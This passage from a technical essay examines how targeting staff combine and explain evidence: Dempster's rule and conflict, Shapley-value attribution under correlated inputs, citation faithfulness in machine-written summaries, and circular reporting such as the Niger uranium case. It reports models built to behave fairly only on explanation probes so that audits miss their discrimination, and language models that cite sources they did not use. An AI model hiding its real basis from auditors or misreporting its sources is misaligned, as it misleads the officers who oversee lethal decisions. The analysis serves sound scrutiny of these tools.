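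For example, one network might put 0.9 on "command post" and 0.1 on "don't know", while another puts 0.9 on "clinic" and 0.1 on "don't know". K is then 0.81, and dividing by 1 − K leaves 0.47 on each answer and 0.05 on "don't know". The combined result puts less weight on "don't know" than either network did, even though the two networks contradict each other.

The combined "don't know" mass can never be larger than either network's own. It is the product of the two networks' "don't know" masses divided by 1 − K, and 1 − K is always at least as large as either mass, because "don't know" contradicts nothing. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) identifies this as a flaw in existing methods, which assume that adding confident opinions always reduces uncertainty, and proposes a different way to combine opinions.

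Other recent work relies on Dempster's rule for the opposite reason. *Divide and Conquer* (2026), on detecting deepfakes, prefers it to averaging because an average smooths over discrepancies between two analyses of the same image. *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition* (October 2026) chose it over Yager's rule, arguing that the division penalises conflicting evidence, for example when a sensor fails or a speaker is sarcastic. This is partly right, since neither of the contradictory networks above prevails. But the division enlarges the surviving masses, and in Zadeh's case it promotes an answer that neither source thought likely.

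The emotion system also treats any K above 0.999 as 0.999, to keep the division from producing numbers too large for the computer. Zadeh's tumour would then get 0.1 instead of 1, and the other 0.9 would be unassigned unless a later step rescaled the result. The cap doesn't alert anyone that the inputs have almost nothing in common.

Zadeh's example remains a standard test for new rules. *A Novel Method for Pignistic Information Fusion in the View of Z-number* (2025) reports as a success that its method gives 0.4999 to each of the two rival answers. That is better than certainty in a third answer, but the equal figures don't show that the sources disagreed. None of these systems is for targeting, so they show how engineers currently handle conflict in general but provide little evidence about any particular military system.

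### Reporting conflict beside the result

The simplest improvement is to display the conflict, K, next to the combined belief. The listed compound would show a belief of 0.90 with a conflict of 0.93, and the compound with one report would show 0.89 with a conflict of 0. This needs no extra computation, since Dempster's rule already calculates K.

Recalculating K without each report in turn can identify the one that disagrees, which K alone can't do. Removing any one of the four supporting reports leaves K at about 0.9, but removing the clinic listing takes it to 0, so the officer knows which document to open. Staff who prefer Bayes' rule can do something similar by keeping the evidence for and against separate. The listed compound then has a factor of 144 for and 16 against, while the other has 9 for and nothing against, although both still have a probability of 0.50.

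As a measure of disagreement, though, K has several faults:

- It can be high when sources agree. If two analysts both split their belief evenly between "command post" and "clinic", their opinions are identical and K is 0.5. El-Mahassni and White's first two sensors favoured the same friendly type and still had a K of 0.54.
- It grows with the number of sources. A third analyst with the same even split raises K to 0.75, so a file with many reports looks more contradictory than a file with few.
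- It depends on what counts as a source. If staff enter the prior of 0.10 as one more set of masses, the single report with a ratio of 9 contradicts it, and K goes from 0 to 0.80.

There is also no agreed level at which K is too high. *Infinite classes of counter-examples* raises this objection to checking K before trusting Dempster's rule, because the theory gives no way to set a threshold in advance. A staff could set one from past cases if it had enough of them with known outcomes.

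A low K is easier to misread than a high one. The four original reports on the compound have a K of 0, which is consistent with four sources that each saw a headquarters independently. K would also be 0 if the neighbour had repeated the intercepted conversation, or if an enemy had staged the calls and antennas to match.

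## Feature attribution when the inputs are correlated

The conflict measure K is zero for the compound's four reports, so it doesn't show which of them raised the probability most. Engineers work that out with feature attribution, a separate family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. An officer would normally see the result as a chart with one bar for each input. The division is exact for the compound under Bayes' rule, which makes it a useful standard for judging attribution in less tidy models.

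### Where the shares are exact

Logarithms turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The natural logarithms of the four ratios add up to 4.97, the logarithm of 144. Each report's share is its own logarithm divided by that total.

| Report | Likelihood ratio | Logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 6 | 1.79 | 36% |
| Image detection | 3 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Human report | 4 | 1.39 | 28% |
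| Model score | 2 | 0.69 | 14% |

The shares are the same whatever order the reports arrive in, because each report adds the same amount to the log odds. A report's effect on the probability does depend on the order. The intercept raises the probability by 0.30 if it comes first (from 0.10 to 0.40) but by 0.21 if it comes last (from 0.73 to 0.94). Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, suggest that log odds may be the more natural scale for dividing up a probability, although people find them hard to interpret.

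Percentage shares are hard to interpret when some evidence counts against the claim. The clinic listing, with its ratio of 1/16, has a logarithm of −2.77, which cuts the total to 2.20. The intercept's share is then 82% and the listing's is −126%. To avoid this, *Which Modality Decides?* (2026), on models that classify images with text, charts the size of each contribution without its sign and keeps the signed values separately. On such a chart, the clinic listing would have the longest bar, at 36%, with no sign that it counts against the strike.

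### Why a trained model has no exact shares

A trained fusion model rarely just adds up its inputs. It may learn that a call matters a great deal when the image shows antennas at the site, and not at all otherwise. Part of the score then comes from the combination, and nothing in the model determines how to divide that part between the call and the image.

Neural networks also mix their inputs, typically by turning each kind of input, called a modality, into a list of numbers and blending the lists. In *Modality-Aware SAM* (2025), a training method for such networks, the numbers that represent one modality already depend on the others through the shared part of the network, so no number near the output comes from the intercept alone.

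A network can also come to rely on one modality and neglect the rest. *Merit* (2026) shows how large this effect may be in models that decode attention from brain recordings (EEG), gaze, head movement and other inputs. EEG alone raised accuracy by 0.19 over the baseline. In seven models that combined all the inputs, EEG received a credit of only 0.08 to 0.12, while an input labelled "fovea" received 0.24 to 0.31. These figures are compatible with training having neglected the EEG, but also with the other inputs having contained the same information.

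### The Shapley value

The best-known way to divide an output that has no natural division is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint payoff among the players of a game. In a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the payoff. The method adds the inputs one at a time, records how much the output changes when input i joins, and averages that change over every possible order:

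φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum covers every group S that leaves out input i, |S| is the number of inputs in the group, and v(S) is the output when only that group is known. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

Four reports can arrive in 24 orders. The intercept adds 1.79 to the log-odds in every order, so its Shapley value is 1.79 and its share is still 36%. Averaged over the orders, it raises the probability by 0.32 out of a total rise of 0.84, or 38%.

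Only the Shapley value has all four of these properties:

- the shares add up to the whole;
- inputs that contribute equally to every group get equal shares;
- an input that never changes anything gets nothing;
- the shares for two games added together are the sums of the separate shares.

These properties don't guarantee a helpful answer when inputs interact. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that multiplies independent inputs whose averages are all zero. Every input gets an equal share of the output, so if the inputs are 10, 1 and 1, each gets a third of the output of 10.

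### Two ways to leave an input out

The formula needs the model's output when only some inputs are known, but a trained model requires a value for every input. The interventional version of the Shapley value fills the gaps with values from ordinary cases, whatever the known inputs are, while the conditional version uses values from cases that match the known inputs. If the inputs are independent, the two versions give the same result.

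The simplest case where they differ is a model that uses only input 1, when input 2 is an exact copy of input 1. Both inputs average 0, and both equal 1 for the prediction being explained.

| Known inputs | Output, interventional | Output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Input 1 only | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the interventional column, input 1 adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and input 2 adds nothing, so the shares are 1 and 0. In the conditional column, knowing input 2 also reveals input 1, so whichever input comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing. The shares are therefore 0.5 each.

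The interventional shares describe what the model computed, which never involved input 2. The conditional shares describe the available information, and input 2 alone was enough to predict the output. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of these methods, the interventional version suits debugging and the conditional version suits measuring how well an input predicts the output.

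An approving officer's question is closer to the conditional one, since he wants to know what the evidence amounts to and has little interest in which column the program read. But two equal bars on an attribution chart look like two separate sources, and he needs to know that one is a copy of the other.

Some variants have people specify how the inputs are related. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes real-world cause-and-effect relations between inputs, which the interventional version ignores. Kumar and colleagues describe another variant, by Frye and colleagues, which averages only over orders in which an original comes before anything derived from it. In the small case, this method gives 1 to the original and 0 to the copy. But somebody has to tell the program which input is the original, so the method depends on provenance and cannot replace it.

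### Tests of the two versions

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version because a program's inputs cause its output. They would therefore measure one input's effect by changing it and leaving the others alone, even if the inputs normally move together. They tested this on linear models, where an input's true contribution is its weight times its distance from the average. In 1,000 runs on simulated data and 1,000 on smartphone sensor data, the interventional values came closer to the true contributions. In the simulations, they were most precise for inputs with a weight of zero.

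Aas and colleagues, at the Norwegian Computing Center, instead treated the conditional values as the correct ones. Kernel SHAP, a popular program, is designed to estimate those values but simplifies the calculation by assuming that the inputs are independent. In simulations with three inputs and a linear model, every alternative they tried was more accurate than Kernel SHAP when the correlation between inputs was above 0.05. With ten inputs and skewed data, Kernel SHAP's average error was 1.182, compared with 0.199 for the best alternative.

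They also applied both methods to a model that predicts mortgage defaults. For one customer, the group of inputs that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under Kernel SHAP, and nobody knows each group's true contribution.

In each case, the researchers tested programs against the version of Shapley values they already favoured. Their tests therefore show how well programs calculate each version, but they can't show which one a user needs. *MCIR* (2026) likewise treats the gap between versions as a difference in what they estimate rather than a general failure of Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that anyone who publishes Shapley values name the version.

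A chart in a target folder may not be labeled as interventional or conditional. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a common program for models built from decision trees, use the interventional version by default. The conditional version requires estimates of how every group of inputs varies with the rest. Available tools for calculating it don't provide margins of error with proven coverage.

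### Duplicates and impossible cases

Kumar and colleagues show that under the conditional version a duplicate input changes the shares even if the model behaves identically on every real case. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 only if a site has both a suspicious call and antennas, and neither counts for anything alone. The call and the antennas get 0.5 each. If the designer adds a third input, a human report that always repeats the call, the antennas' share rises to 0.67, while the call and the report get 0.17 each.

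Repeating the call cuts its combined share from a half to a third. If either a call or antennas were enough for a score of 1, the copy would instead raise that share to two-thirds. A reviewer who did not know how the model combined its inputs could not predict whether the copy would make the call's share too high or too low.

The interventional version gives no share to a copy that the model ignores. But it tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a human report without the call it always repeats. The model wasn't trained on these combinations, yet its outputs for them still affect the shares. According to Kumar and colleagues, Slack and colleagues exploited this weakness in 2020 by designing models that discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial ones, so that Kernel SHAP's explanations made the models look fair. A contractor could use the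 same trick to hide a targeting model's reliance on a weak source.

### When explanations disagree

Shapley values have several alternatives, and users often run more than one method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted the risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants.

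They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about 25 practitioners and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because methods that measure different things should give different results, but users still have no sound way to choose between them.

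*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree. That would make charts more consistent, but the agreement would then result from the training and no longer be a reason to trust the explanations.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit. It applies to any method, including Shapley values, whose shares add up to the gap between the output and a baseline, and which gives each input in a purely additive model the share it would get alone. For flexible models such as ordinary neural networks, any given share is compatible with any behaviour of the model near the case in question. An intercept with a share of zero might have no local effect on the score, or a small change in it might move the score sharply. Without further assumptions, someone who sees only the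 share can't be sure of telling which is true any better than by guessing at random.

Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)², and x has mean 0 and variance 1. The output is at its maximum when x = 1, so any change in x lowers it. Yet the Shapley value at that point is +2, which suggests that a higher x would raise the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. The theorem does not apply to linear models, such as the compound's log-odds sum, but a neural network that fuses the same four reports generally would not be linear.

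*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, in models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an input that appears in no minimal explanation of the output can get a larger Shapley value than one that does appear in such an explanation. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if equally good models can rank two correlated inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can be at once faithful to the model, stable from one model to the next, and complete. Retraining a targeting model could therefore swap the order of the intercept and the human report on the chart without changing the model's accuracy.

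### Attribution by kind of source

A fusion model may have thousands of inputs but only a few kinds of source, so a program can try every combination of sources. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) tried all 64 combinations of six kinds of patient data. It calculated each kind's share of the prediction twice, once against a patient with average values throughout and once against the average prediction for a sample of real patients. Both calculations were exact, but they gave different answers where the model filled missing data with averages.

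*Which Modality Decides?* separates what an image and a text each contribute alone from what only the pair contributes, using runs in which the program swaps one or both for a reference. For the model that needs both a call and antennas, this would give 0 to each alone and 1 to the pair, which is more informative than giving half to each. For the compound's Bayesian sum, the joint contribution of the intercept and the human report is 0. It would be 0 whether or not the neighbour was repeating the call, because it measures how the model combines its inputs, not where they came from.

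*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) divides information into parts that are unique to one source, shared between sources, or present only in the combination. It also criticises an earlier measure that adds up absolute Shapley values for each modality, because that discards direction and interactions. An officer could not tell from a large shared part whether sources had copied each other or truly corroborated each other, since two neighbours who had separately watched staff officers arrive would also share information.

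The size of a share also doesn't indicate whether the conclusion is right. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), on speech recognition from sound and video, notes that Shapley values measure contribution to the output regardless of whether the output is accurate. The usual alternative, described in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), is to divide up the model's predictive performance instead. That requires cases with known outcomes, which are scarce in targeting, and it would rate human reporting in general, not one neighbour's account.

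### Grouping, ablation and retraining

Aas and colleagues suggest grouping correlated inputs and adding up the shares in each group. For the compound, the intercept and the human report together have 64%, and using the group total avoids having to decide how to split it. If the inputs interact, the total depends on whether the program groups them before or after calculating shares. In the model that needs both a call and antennas, the call and its copy get a third if the program calculates their shares separately and then adds them, but a half if it treats them as one input from the start.

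Choosing the groups is the harder problem. Aas and colleagues form them from correlations in the training data. If informants rarely repeat intercepted calls, the program will put intercepts and human reports in separate groups, even if one neighbour did repeat a call. Grouping by type of intelligence also separates them. Only grouping by origin puts the two reports together, and that requires somebody to have recorded the origin.

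Ablation, which means running the model again without a source, answers the officer's question more directly than an attribution share does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated runs of the model as an alternative to attribution. Their method can need many runs, about 20,000 in one example with ten pixels, but there are only 16 ways to include or leave out four reports.

Measuring an input's effect by removing it requires deciding what "without" means. *Modality-Aware SAM* replaces a missing modality with zeros. For a count of intercepted calls, a zero could mean that nobody was listening or that the site was silent. With the example's rates, 40 of 100 real command posts and 90 of 100 other compounds would have no such call in a week, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.44. The other three reports put the probability that the compound is a command post at 0.73 if nobody was listening,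 and hearing nothing while listening lowers it to 0.54.

Ablation also misleads if a copy of the removed source remains in the input, so the reviewer has to remove the intercept and the neighbour's repetition of it together.

Another option is to retrain the model without a source and see how much worse it performs. Krishna and colleagues describe a version of this, called Remove and Retrain, for checking whether the inputs that an explanation ranks highest matter. Retraining avoids giving a model inputs unlike those it was trained on, but correlated sources can substitute for each other. A model retrained without intercepts may rely on human reports and lose little accuracy, and the reverse may also hold. Each source then looks dispensable, although removing both could make the model far less accurate. Retraining also requires the training data and access to the model, and it produces a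 different model from the one that scored the compound.

### An intercept and a human report with one origin

Suppose the neighbour heard about the headquarters from the man on the telephone, and the reviewer, who has an attribution chart, doesn't know this. The table compares the possible charts with the shares that a correct treatment of the evidence would give. The conditional column assumes that intercepts and human reports always occurred together in the training data, and that every input averages zero, as in the two-input case.

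| Report | Interventional chart | Conditional chart | Correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 36% | 32% | 50% |
| Human report | 28% | 32% | 0% |
| Image detection | 22% | 22% | 31% |
| Model score | 14% | 14% | 19% |

Either chart would correctly show the reviewer that the human report raised the score substantially, which is a good reason to open that report's file. It would also show whether the model had ignored a source the folder cites.

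But both charts present the human report as a major contributor, and both would look the same if the neighbour had seen the headquarters himself. If intercepts and human reports seldom occurred together in the training data, the conditional chart would be close to the interventional one, because there would be little dependence to account for. The method reflects patterns across many past cases, so it does not show that these two reports share an origin.

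The percentages also don't show that the shared origin cuts the compound's probability from 0.94 to 0.80, because the bars add up to 100% either way. To get the last column, a reviewer needs to know that the neighbour's information came from the caller. The officer who took the neighbour's report could have recorded that if he asked how the neighbour knew.

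## Citations in machine-written intelligence summaries

Instead of an attribution chart, an approving officer may read a paragraph that a language model wrote from the reports on the compound, with a reference after each sentence. He can open each reference and read the document, which he can't do with a bar on a chart. But the document may not support the sentence, or the model may not have used it to write the sentence.

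### How a summary gets its references

Most such systems use retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts documents into short passages, ranks them by how well they match the request and puts the top few into the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, predicting each from the prompt, the text so far and its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Because the parameters affect its predictions, the model can state facts that appear in none of the passages. Researchers call this answering from memory.

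Some systems instruct the model to add a reference as it writes each sentence. Others run a separate search for supporting passages once the text is finished. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that references added afterwards cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer. References written along with the text may do so, but are not guaranteed to.

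The references also cover only part of what the model read. In field data from *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT cited 13.3% of the pages its searches returned, Claude 19.9% and Grok 1.8%. An uncited page may still have influenced the wording. An officer who requests the same summary twice could also get different references. In *CITECHOICE* (2026), the decision to cite a particular source changed in 15% of cases when 120 answers were generated a second time.

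### Correct citations and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the cited document supports the sentence. Wallat and colleagues' formal definition of a faithful citation also requires that the document helped cause the model to write the sentence.

Suppose the model's training data included an old news article that called the compound an army headquarters. The model could repeat that claim from memory and cite the neighbour's report. The citation would be correct, because an officer who opened the report would find the same claim there. But it would not be faithful, because the model would have written the sentence without the report.

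If a model starts from a remembered conclusion and then cites a neighbour's report that supports it, this matters little to an officer who reads the report and judges it for himself. It matters more if staff later discover that the neighbour lied and remove his report, because the model may write the same sentence again with a different reference. The model may also pass over evidence against its conclusion, such as the health ministry's list of clinics, and checking the cited documents would not reveal the omission.

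### How often the cited document supports the sentence

Early work measured only correctness. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reports that on ALCE, a 2023 benchmark for long answers with citations, even the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 newer models with web search on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were relevant, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

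When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts from different pages when combining many of them, but they did not test this directly.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Another language model judged whether the sources supported each sentence, and the researchers checked only 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand. Their software also applied a reference at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the model may have meant it to cover fewer. Newer models have since replaced both of those tested. Still, it is evidently much easier for a model to give a working link to a relevant page than to write a sentence that the page supports.

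### How often the cited document led to the sentence

Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations were faithful by planting text in documents. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model built for answering with citations, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from the answer, typically two to four words, into a different document and asked again. The phrase alone doesn't support the claim, so a model that cited the altered document was probably matching words.

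When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the first answer had cited it for something else.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

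The citation followed the planted words in 9% to 15% of cases across three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% of cases in a set of web texts. The control rate was zero. These rates are far below 57%, partly because Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those where the model didn't repeat the phrase. Excluding those cases would raise their figures to roughly 25% at most, so the remaining gap must come from differences in the model, the prompt or the passages.

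The researchers acknowledge another interpretation of the result. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it might simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check the cases by hand to see which interpretation fits better.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a value that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages, usually a date, and replaced it with a false one throughout the passages. If the model then gave the false value, it had used the passages, and if it still gave the original, it had answered from memory.

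Six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters drew 1.2% to 15.7% of their classifiable answers from memory rather than from the passages they were given. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same rate as for answers from the passages, so a citation did not help a reader tell which answers came from memory.

Most answers followed the passages, but models fell back on memory more often when the new value was less plausible. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. A correct report that the enemy has left the compound could be similarly implausible given the older text a model was trained on. However, the test covered dates and numbers, not changes in a building's use.

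About a quarter of the largest model's records included the false value from the passage, the value the model remembered, and a note that the source seemed wrong. These records were more useful because an officer reading them would know about the conflict.

Abbas and colleagues also tried the standard automatic check, in which a model judges whether the cited passage supports the claim. It did no better than chance at telling remembered answers from the others. They blame the method, because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is plausible in ordinary use, but it doesn't fully explain this test. The researchers had removed the remembered value from the passages, so none of the 35 remembered answers from the 7-billion-parameter model agreed with its citation on that value, and the checker also missed a contradiction between an answer and its passage.

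### Removing documents to see what changes

Ablation, which works for a scoring model, also works for a language model. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random sets of sentences from the prompt and calculate how probable the original answer is each time. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

log odds of the answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is in the prompt and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is that sentence's attribution score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a prompt with 98 sentences.

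The method measures how much a sentence influenced the answer, whether or not the sentence supports it. It can therefore find a passage that the model misread, which a search for supporting text would miss. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used it to find text that an attacker had planted in the prompt to control the answer.

Copies cause problems here, as they do for Shapley values. Suppose the prompt contains the neighbour's report and a daily intelligence summary that repeats it, and the model would write that the compound is a headquarters given either one. The figures in the table are invented.

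| Documents in the prompt | Probability of the sentence | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Neighbour's report only | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Daily summary only | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Removing either document alone changes nothing, so both seem irrelevant. ContextCite's formula does better, giving each a weight of about 2.2, but it can't show that the summary came from the neighbour.

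Removing passages is also a poor way to detect answers that come from the model's memory. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on the 7-billion-parameter model, it ranked a remembered answer as more suspect than one taken from the passages 50.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their explanation is that removing a passage hardly matters, whichever source the model used, if other passages or the model's memory can supply the same value. ContextCite was not designed for this test, and 35 remembered answers is a small sample.

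Comparing the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without all the passages gave a better signal, which scored 0.79 on average. But fewer than half of the answers it flagged as coming from memory actually did. The signal mostly reflects whether the model already knew the fact, and models often take a fact from the passages even when they already know it.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone cannot establish faithfulness, so researchers must examine a model's internal computation. An approving officer does not have the access or time to do this.

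### What summarising does to the wording

Intelligence reports express uncertainty in words such as "possibly" and "according to". The best measurements of how well machine-written summaries preserve such words come from medicine and science. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on clinical text. With a plain prompt, their summaries scored 43–46% on a measure of preserved uncertainty, and a more careful prompt raised the scores to 56–63%. When the models distorted a hedge, they almost always turned it into a definite statement.

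*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives an example of a model paraphrasing a radiologist's tentative reading of a scan as a definite diagnosis. Machine summaries also broaden scientific findings. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), the odds that a conclusion was a generalisation were about twice as high in 4,300 machine summaries as in the original abstracts.

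*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese videos mainly removed conversational hedges, while formal ones mostly remained. If the same happens when intelligence text is shortened, an analyst's "probably" would be more likely to survive than a neighbour's "as far as I know".

In an invented case, a neighbour reports that a compound is a headquarters "as far as he knows". A daily summary mentions "local reporting" of a headquarters there, and an intercept report places a speaker who passed on orders "probably" at the compound. A model might combine these as "Intercepts and several local reports confirm a headquarters at the compound", citing all three documents.

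Each reference leads to a relevant document, but the daily summary omits both hedges, and the three documents together don't justify "confirm". The summary also presents one neighbour's account as several local reports. If staff then treated the summary as another human report with a likelihood ratio of 4, they would raise the compound's probability from 0.94 to 0.98 without any new information.

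Retrieval software can give a model several copies of the same report. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that widely used frameworks such as LangChain and LlamaIndex don't remove duplicate passages by default. The filter it proposes removes only exact copies, so a reworded report would get through. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) found that giving a model up to five copies or paraphrases of a document generally did not make its answers more correct. It did not test whether models describe one report as several.

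### Language models in US targeting software

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude scans and summarises relevant documents for the Maven Smart System. CSIS describes a Palantir example from March 2026 in which an outside AI system's object detections went into Maven, where analysts could ask a language model about them. A citation in the model's answer might lead to a detection record instead of something a person wrote.

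These accounts do not cover whether the summaries include references, whether the references lead to raw reporting or to finished summaries, or how often the cited text supports the sentence citing it. Onweller and colleagues note that Anthropic sells a citation feature that identifies the exact characters in a source document, but there is no public confirmation that Maven uses it. It is unclear which model will replace Claude in Maven, and test results vary so much between models that one model's results would be a poor guide to its successor's.

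References could still be an improvement on uncited human summaries. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. An officer who doubts a sentence in one of these summaries has to find its author or search the reports himself. Human authors also drop hedges and rely on memory. With a linked reference, he can open the document in seconds. Even a wrong reference is useful if he reads it, because he learns that the sentence lacks support.

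That advantage depends on the officer opening the link, which is hard to do for every sentence when a force strikes hundreds of targets a day. A system could make the check quicker by showing the cited words beside each sentence. He would then see "as far as he knows" next to "confirm" without opening the link.

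## Old target designations and model outputs reused as new evidence

Opening a linked document lets an officer check a sentence against its source, but it doesn't show him where the document's author got the claim. If the neighbour's account and the model score both go back to the man on the intercepted call, three of the compound's four reports have a single origin. This is circular reporting, in which staff count one report as several. It can happen even when every copy is accurate and correctly cited.

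### One claim in five records

Suppose the intercept catches a man at the compound passing on orders. The same man tells the neighbour that the compound is a headquarters. The neighbour repeats this to an allied intelligence service, which shares a human intelligence report but, to protect its informant, leaves out how the neighbour knew.

An analyst now has two reports of different kinds from two services, and they agree, so he enters the compound in the shared database as a suspected command post. That night the scoring model runs. Its features include the number of intercepted calls from a site and the site's category in the database, so the compound's score rises. A week later a second analyst finds an intercept, a human report and a high score. He adds the image detection and files a nomination with four sources.

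The human report and the model score only repeat the intercept, so only the intercept and the image detection count as separate evidence. Their likelihood ratios multiply to 6 × 3 = 18, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. The probability is therefore 0.67, compared with 0.94 when all four are treated as independent. Out of 100 compounds with a file like this one, about 33 would not be command posts, while the officer would expect 6.

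The neighbour may also have seen something himself, such as staff officers arriving. His report would then deserve a ratio above 1, and the full ratio of 4 would raise the probability to 0.89. The file doesn't contain the information the officer needs to choose between 0.67 and 0.89.

The loop can also repeat. Suppose the force postpones the strike and staff nominate the compound again a month later. If the analyst starts from last month's 0.94 and adds the same four reports, the odds rise from 16 to 1 to 2,304 to 1, a probability of 0.9996, even though nobody has learned anything new. The old designation may also be out of date, but double counting inflates the probability even when the designation is recent.

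### The Niger uranium reports

Governments made this mistake before the 2003 Iraq war with claims that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. Between October 2001 and March 2002, the CIA issued three reports of a deal, all based on information from the same foreign intelligence service. The second contained what the service presented as the verbatim text of an agreement for 500 tons a year, a level of detail that impressed analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. The service did not explain how it had obtained the information. State Department analysts doubted the deal from the start, partly because a French consortium controlled Niger's mines.

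The claim then spread through the agencies' publications. In February 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper whose title stated that Niger had signed the deal, without commenting on the reporting's credibility. In July, the Department of Energy listed the deal as one of three signs that Iraq might be restarting its nuclear programme. A September paper from the Defense Intelligence Agency described Iraq as "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, and the agencies' joint estimate in October used the same words. A reader in October would have found three papers and a joint estimate in agreement, although all four relied on the same foreign intelligence service for the Niger claim.

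In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador to Niger to look for other evidence. A former prime minister told him that in 1999 a businessman had pressed him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations". The former prime minister took this to mean uranium and let the matter drop, and he knew of no contract. A CIA reports officer saw this as some confirmation of the foreign service's reporting. The former prime minister was a separate source, but his account supported only the claim that Iraq might have been interested in uranium, not the claim of a signed agreement.

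France then appeared to be another source. In November 2002 a French official told US diplomats that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium in Niger and believed it. By then an Italian journalist had given the US embassy in Rome copies of documents about the supposed deal. On 3 March 2003 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the documents were forged, and a day later the US government learned that the French had based their initial assessment on the same documents. The CIA decided that its own three reports also came from the forgeries and recalled the reports in April.

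CIA analysts could have found the link between the documents and the reports earlier. They did not ask for copies of the documents in October 2002 because they believed the foreign service had already sent them the text word for word. If it had, the documents and the reports were one piece of evidence, and a forgery in either would have discredited both.

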